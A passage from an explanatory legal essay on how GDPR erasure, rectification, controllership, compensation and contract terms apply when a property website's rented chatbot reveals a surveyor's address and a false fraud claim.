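- the publishers that received his details from the firm, which must in turn inform anyone they supplied;
- search engines, as far as is reasonable given the available technology and the cost.

The last of these was not much of a burden in Belgium, where Google handled 90% to 99% of searches, depending on the device.

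### When a new model brings the address back

Suppose the website's filter blocks the exact text "Kerkstraat 14", the surveyor's address. In June the provider moves its customers to a new model trained on a fresh copy of the web. The new model writes "number 14 in the Kerkstraat", the filter misses it, and a buyer gets the address.

This resembles the Proximus case, in which a firm dealt with a request in its own system and a routine update from its supplier undid the result. The website could hardly blame the provider if it had never told the provider about the request or tested the new model. It should do both, whether or not a court would apply *Proximus* to chatbots.

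However, the surveyor never consented to anything, so the provider and the website have no shared consent for him to withdraw. Each probably relies on its own legitimate interests. If he objects to the website's use of his address, the provider can still argue that it has compelling grounds for its own processing. Unlike the man in Belgium, he can't count on one letter to the website to exercise his rights against both.

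Telenet could also fix its list by changing one record. The provider has no such record in its weights, so even a willing provider may need to retrain the model. It can at least remove the surveyor's pages from the training data for the next model, which is more like correcting Telenet's list.

Finally, Telenet sent Proximus the man's details as a separate item, which Proximus could have checked before publishing. The website never receives the weights, so it can check only the replies and has to guess which questions might make the model output the address.

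*Proximus* fits the website's retrieval index much better. If the website buys its directory of surveyors from a data company and imports a new copy every month, the next import could restore the address the website deleted in March, which would repeat Proximus's mistake almost exactly. The website should tell the data company about the request and check every import against a list of deleted entries before the chatbot uses it.

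### Who has to notify whom

Article 19 requires the firm to inform recipients of rectification and restriction as well as erasure. If the person asks, the firm must also tell that person who the recipients are. Telenet was a supplier, not a recipient, so the CJEU based the duty to inform Telenet on the general duties in Articles 5(2) and 24 to take appropriate measures and be able to demonstrate compliance.

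Under Article 17(2), a firm that made personal data public and has to erase them must also take reasonable steps to tell other controllers processing the data that the person wants them to erase any links to the data or copies of them. The table shows how both articles apply to the surveyor.

| Situation | Who should inform whom | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The website erases conversations that it also sent to the provider | Website informs provider (Article 19) | Covers those conversations, not the training data |
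| The provider erases his address from the model | Provider informs those who received it (Article 19) | Unclear whether API customers count as recipients |
| The website removes his address from its public directory, which others have copied | Website informs search engines and any developer it knows has copied the page (Article 17(2)) | Only reasonable steps |
| The website corrects the fraud claim | Website informs the buyers who received it (Article 19) | Only those it can identify |

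The third situation gives the website its best reason to write to the provider about training data. If the provider scraped the surveyor's address from the website's own directory, the website may have to pass on his request because it made the address public. If the address came from another site, Article 17(2) applies to that site's operator instead.

But even here, the website only has to inform the provider. Neither Article 17(2) nor Article 19 states that the recipient must do what the sender wants. As the controller of its own training, the provider has to decide whether the surveyor has a ground for erasure and whether an exception applies. It might conclude that removing his pages from the next training run is enough. If the website disagrees, neither article lets it force a change to the weights. A supervisory authority or a court can order a controller to erase data, but usually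 only the surveyor is in a position to ask for this.

The website should therefore not forward his request as an ordinary customer support ticket. It can ask for his written authorisation to submit the request on his behalf, or give him the provider's privacy contact and the test results so that he can write to the provider himself. Either option makes it harder for the provider to claim that it never received a request from him.

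### Who is the controller for data that come out of the weights

No court appears to have decided who the controller is when a rented model produces someone's home address. There are three main answers, and two CJEU rulings on other technologies help to assess them.

In *Fashion ID* (2019), an online clothes shop had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. The button sent visitors' data to Facebook even if they didn't click it or had no Facebook account. The shop could not influence what Facebook did with the data afterwards. The CJEU held that the shop was a joint controller with Facebook for collecting and transmitting the data, but not for Facebook's later processing. The case arose under the GDPR's predecessor, which defined a controller in much the same way.

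The second ruling, *Russmedia*, dates from 2 December 2025. An unknown person had used Russmedia's Romanian online marketplace to post a false advertisement saying that a woman offered sexual services, with her photographs and phone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. The CJEU held that Russmedia and the advertiser were joint controllers, although Russmedia did not write the advertisement or know that it was false.

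The website can argue that the provider alone bears the erasure duty. It can cite *Fashion ID* for the view that it is not a controller for earlier steps in the chain whose purposes and means it did not determine. The website did not choose the training data or decide how long to keep the weights. Putting the duty on the provider also makes practical sense, because no other firm can change the model.

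This works well for the weights but badly for the replies. The clothes shop had no access to the data either, yet it was a controller for the transmission because it had added the button to its site, and no data would have reached Facebook without that button. Likewise, the buyer would not have received the surveyor's address from this chatbot if the website had not launched it. *Russmedia* also makes it hard for the website to avoid responsibility by arguing that someone else's system wrote the text.

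Hamburg's Commissioner considers the deployer responsible for the inputs and outputs of its own chatbot service. This gives the surveyor a firm he can find, and that firm can block his address the same day.

Moerel and Storm, in *Data subjects as controllers*, object that treating a chatbot provider's customer as the controller for prompts and replies could leave nobody responsible when that customer is a consumer, because the GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities. They cite the EDPB's ChatGPT taskforce, which considers it unfair for a company to shift its GDPR responsibilities onto users. The property website is a business, so it can't use the household exemption and this gap doesn't arise. However, the taskforce's statement doesn't protect business customers from taking on a provider's risks.

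A better objection here is that the provider may have thousands of customers. If each customer were responsible only for its own chatbot, and the provider for none of the replies, the surveyor would have to find and contact every customer. The CJEU wanted to spare the subscriber in *Proximus* much the same trouble.

The ICO leans towards treating the provider and the website as joint controllers, and in some ways this describes the facts best. The provider determines what the model can produce, the website decides who can use it and for what purpose, and both make money from the service. In *Russmedia* the CJEU repeated that joint controllers need not make their decisions together, as long as the decisions complement each other and each has a tangible effect on the purposes and means of the processing.

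It is less certain that a provider has its own purpose in each reply when it processes prompts only for its customer. Russmedia's terms let it use, modify and distribute advertisements and transfer them to partners. The main API providers take much narrower rights and do not train on customers' data by default. Korpisaari (2026), in *The CJEU's Russmedia Judgment*, considers it uncertain how far the result depended on those broad terms, and suggests that platforms with narrower rights might not be joint controllers. Woods (2025), in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*, notes that the Court seems to list its reasons as alternatives, so any one of them might be enough. If Woods is right, a firm that earns money from the replies and shapes how they reach users could be a joint controller even if it takes only narrow rights.

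The most defensible approach is probably to assign responsibility for each operation separately, as the CJEU did in *Fashion ID*. The provider is the controller for training the model and storing the weights, while the website is a controller for showing replies to home buyers. The two could be joint controllers for generating the reply, or the provider could be the website's processor for that step, depending on the contract and what the provider does with the data.

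The CJEU accepts that joint controllers can have different levels of responsibility, because they may be involved at different stages and to different degrees, so joint control would not make the website responsible for everything. But each controller needs its own legal basis. If both rely on legitimate interests, the provider needs an interest of its own and can't rely on the website's interest in helping home buyers. They must also make the main points of their Article 26 arrangement available to the people concerned.

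### How far *Russmedia* applies to a chatbot

*Russmedia* also requires marketplace operators to identify advertisements that contain sensitive data before publishing them, check who is placing them, and refuse to publish them unless the advertiser is the person described or has that person's explicit consent. Operators must also take security measures against copying, although they are not automatically liable for every copy. The law firm Schjødt summarises a more lenient view, under which an operator that acts as a processor would not have to check the advertisements' content.

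If these duties applied to chatbots, the website would have to check replies for sensitive data before showing them. A filter can do some of this, though doing it perfectly would be hard. The case for such a duty is strongest for claims about someone's health or sex life, which are sensitive even if they are false. The surveyor's home address is not sensitive data in this sense, and neither is the fraud claim, though the GDPR has a separate rule for data about criminal convictions and offences. Korpisaari also reads the judgment narrowly, because it involved obviously harmful content and an anonymous advertiser whom the woman could hardly hold to account. In the chatbot case, by contrast, the website knows who its provider is.

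The more important finding for the surveyor is that a controller must be able to demonstrate that the personal data it publishes are accurate. This would be difficult for a website that lets a model describe named professionals from memory, and much easier for one that takes professional status only from the official register.

Russmedia had argued that it merely hosted other people's content and so could use the exemption from liability in the EU's e-Commerce Directive. The CJEU held that this exemption can't limit duties under the GDPR. The Digital Services Act has since replaced those provisions. Korpisaari expects the same result under the new law, while Woods notes that its wording differs and finds the effect unclear. A chatbot operator would have a weaker argument than Russmedia, since no user wrote the chatbot's reply.

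### Hosted, shared and public models

How far an erasure can spread depends on how the provider distributes its model. Grasshoff and colleagues distinguish three cases.

If a provider offers the model only as a service, as the website's provider does, it has only its own copy to update, but removing the surveyor's address from the weights is no easier.

A provider may instead give the model to selected firms that run it themselves. Article 19 then requires the provider to tell these firms about an erasure unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, and CNIL wants it to send them the updated model as well. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so sending it to 5,000 firms would mean transferring 700 terabytes. Grasshoff and colleagues know of no established way to systematically reduce the amount of data transferred.

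If the provider has published the weights for anyone to download, Article 17(2) requires it only to take reasonable steps to inform other controllers of an erasure request. Reaching everyone is practically impossible. People have downloaded Meta's Llama models more than a billion times, and many of them left no contact details. Grasshoff and colleagues suggest building an update mechanism into published models, like those in ordinary software, but someone who runs a model offline could ignore it. They also point out that Article 17(2) has no equivalent for rectification. If a published model had memorised the fraud claim, its developer would have no comparable duty to tell the public that the claim was false.

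Firms also build new models from downloaded ones. One firm fine-tunes a model, another combines the result with a different model, and a third builds a chatbot on it. Grasshoff and colleagues call these derivatives "models in the dark", because firms in the chain typically know only their immediate suppliers and customers. The derivatives may still contain the surveyor's address after the original developer removes it, and if the surveyor complains to the chatbot firm instead, the address may remain in every earlier model. Releasing a corrected original doesn't solve this, because each firm would have to repeat its own changes on the new version.

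An API customer may be part of such a chain without realising it. Some API providers host open models that other companies trained. If the website's provider does this, it may not have the training data, and the original developer may not know that the website exists. The provider does have the weights, so it can still try to make the model unlearn the address, or replace the model. The website's operator should therefore ask who trained the model as well as who hosts it, as part of the check that the EDPB expects before deployment.

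Grasshoff and colleagues suggest that a firm further down the chain may sometimes be better placed to make the correction than the developer of the original model, for instance if the developer lacks the resources. They also suggest that standard procedures could help firms agree on who should do it. For now, the surveyor has to rely on each firm passing his request to the next.

### Who pays the surveyor

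Under Article 82, anyone who suffers financial damage or non-financial damage such as distress because of a GDPR infringement can claim compensation from the controller or processor. If several firms are involved in the same processing and are each responsible for the damage, the person can claim the full amount from any of them. A firm that pays it can then recover the others' shares.

Suppose buyers cancelled €4,500 worth of surveys because of the fraud claim. The surveyor sues only the website, because it is local and he has its replies. The court awards him the €4,500 plus €1,500 for distress, and the website pays the full €6,000. If the provider was responsible for two thirds of the damage, the website can claim €4,000 from the provider and bears the remaining €2,000.

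This saves the surveyor from working out who did what inside the chatbot, but it is risky for the website, which has to pay first and then prove the provider's share, possibly against a much larger company. If the provider goes bankrupt, the website may never recover the €4,000.

The provider might also deny that the two firms were involved in the same processing, arguing that it only trained the model and that the website alone decided to show replies about surveyors. If a court agreed, the website could not use this route to recover the money, though the surveyor might still get the same amount.

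A firm escapes liability under Article 82(3) if it proves that it is "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage. This is a high standard. The provider could meet it if the false claim came from the website's directory and the model only repeated it. The website would have a harder time, because it chose to let buyers ask about named surveyors. It might succeed if it had tested the chatbot carefully and blocked questions about disciplinary records, and the error came from an unforeseeable fault in the provider's system. It would be very unlikely to escape liability for harm that occurred after the surveyor sent it the screenshot and it did nothing.

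The website's test records could settle this question, because they show whether the claim still appeared with retrieval switched off. A firm that didn't keep these results may be unable to prove the other firm's share of the liability.

A provider acting as a processor has a further defence, because it is liable only if it broke a GDPR duty that applies specifically to processors, or acted outside or against the website's lawful instructions. A provider whose model generates a false reply in the normal way might have done neither. The surveyor could still sue the provider as the controller of the training, but he would have to link his loss to an infringement in that training.

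Responsibility for damage is harder to assign when the damage spreads, for example if a buyer posts the chatbot's reply on a property forum and other sites copy it. Korpisaari notes that *Russmedia* does not explain when later copying breaks the causal link to the first publication. The CJEU observed that the woman lost control of her data because of the original unlawful advertisement, which would help the surveyor. The website would reply that it gave the claim to one person in a private conversation, whereas Russmedia published the advertisement to the whole internet.

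### Fines

An authority fines a firm for that firm's own infringement, and Article 82 doesn't let the firm recover part of the fine from a supplier. The maximum fine for breaching people's rights or the basic principles is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is half that for most organisational duties, including the arrangement between joint controllers.

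A small website is unlikely to be fined anything near these amounts. In the Belgian case, Proximus was responsible for its own processes even though the unwanted update came from Telenet. Similarly, an authority could fine the website for ignoring the surveyor's letter or for having no way to keep his address blocked after an update. It would have much less reason to fine the website for leaving data in weights it can't access. The CJEU ruled in December 2023 that a fine requires intent or negligence. A website that blocked the address, informed the provider and kept testing could show it had taken care.

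### Contract terms that help

Since the GDPR doesn't let the website give its provider orders about the base model, a contract is its main way to get a firm commitment. The standard API terms generally don't cover personal data in that model, so the website should try to add terms on the following points.

| Term | What the provider agrees to do | Why it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Route for requests | Accept prompts and screenshots through a named contact, and treat them as requests from the person if he has authorised this | The request doesn't get lost in customer support |
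| Deadlines | Confirm receipt in 2 working days, try to block the data in 7 days, and report its findings in 14 | The website can include the answer in its own reply within a month |
| Model changes | Give 30 days' notice and test access, and state whether the new model reflects earlier requests | The website can test before buyers use the new model |
| Blocks that carry over | Apply existing blocks to new versions | An update is less likely to bring the address back |
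| Regulators' orders | Report any order that affects the model | The website can prepare a replacement |
| Indemnity | Pay for losses caused by its training or by failing to act on a request | The website has a contractual claim as well as Article 82 |

Under these deadlines, if a request reached the website on 3 March and the provider on 5 March, the website would have a report by 19 March. It would then have two weeks to test the result before its own deadline on 3 April.

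A liability cap can limit how much the website recovers under an indemnity. Many contracts cap a supplier's liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous year, so a website that paid €1,800 might recover only that much of a €4,000 contractual claim. The website would then argue that the cap doesn't affect its separate right to recover the provider's share under Article 82. The GDPR doesn't address whether a cap can limit that right, so the contract should exclude data protection claims from the cap or set a higher one for them. Some countries' laws may also prevent a firm from recovering its regulatory fines from another.

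None of these terms binds the surveyor. If the conditions in Article 82 are met, he can still claim the full €6,000 from the website, even if the contract makes the provider responsible for everything.

A small customer may not be able to negotiate any of this. It can still compare providers' standard terms before choosing one, use an API that lets it stay on a fixed model version while it tests the next, and send requests through the provider's public privacy form. If a provider accepts requests about its model only from the person concerned, the website should tell the surveyor in its first reply, so he has time to write to the provider himself.
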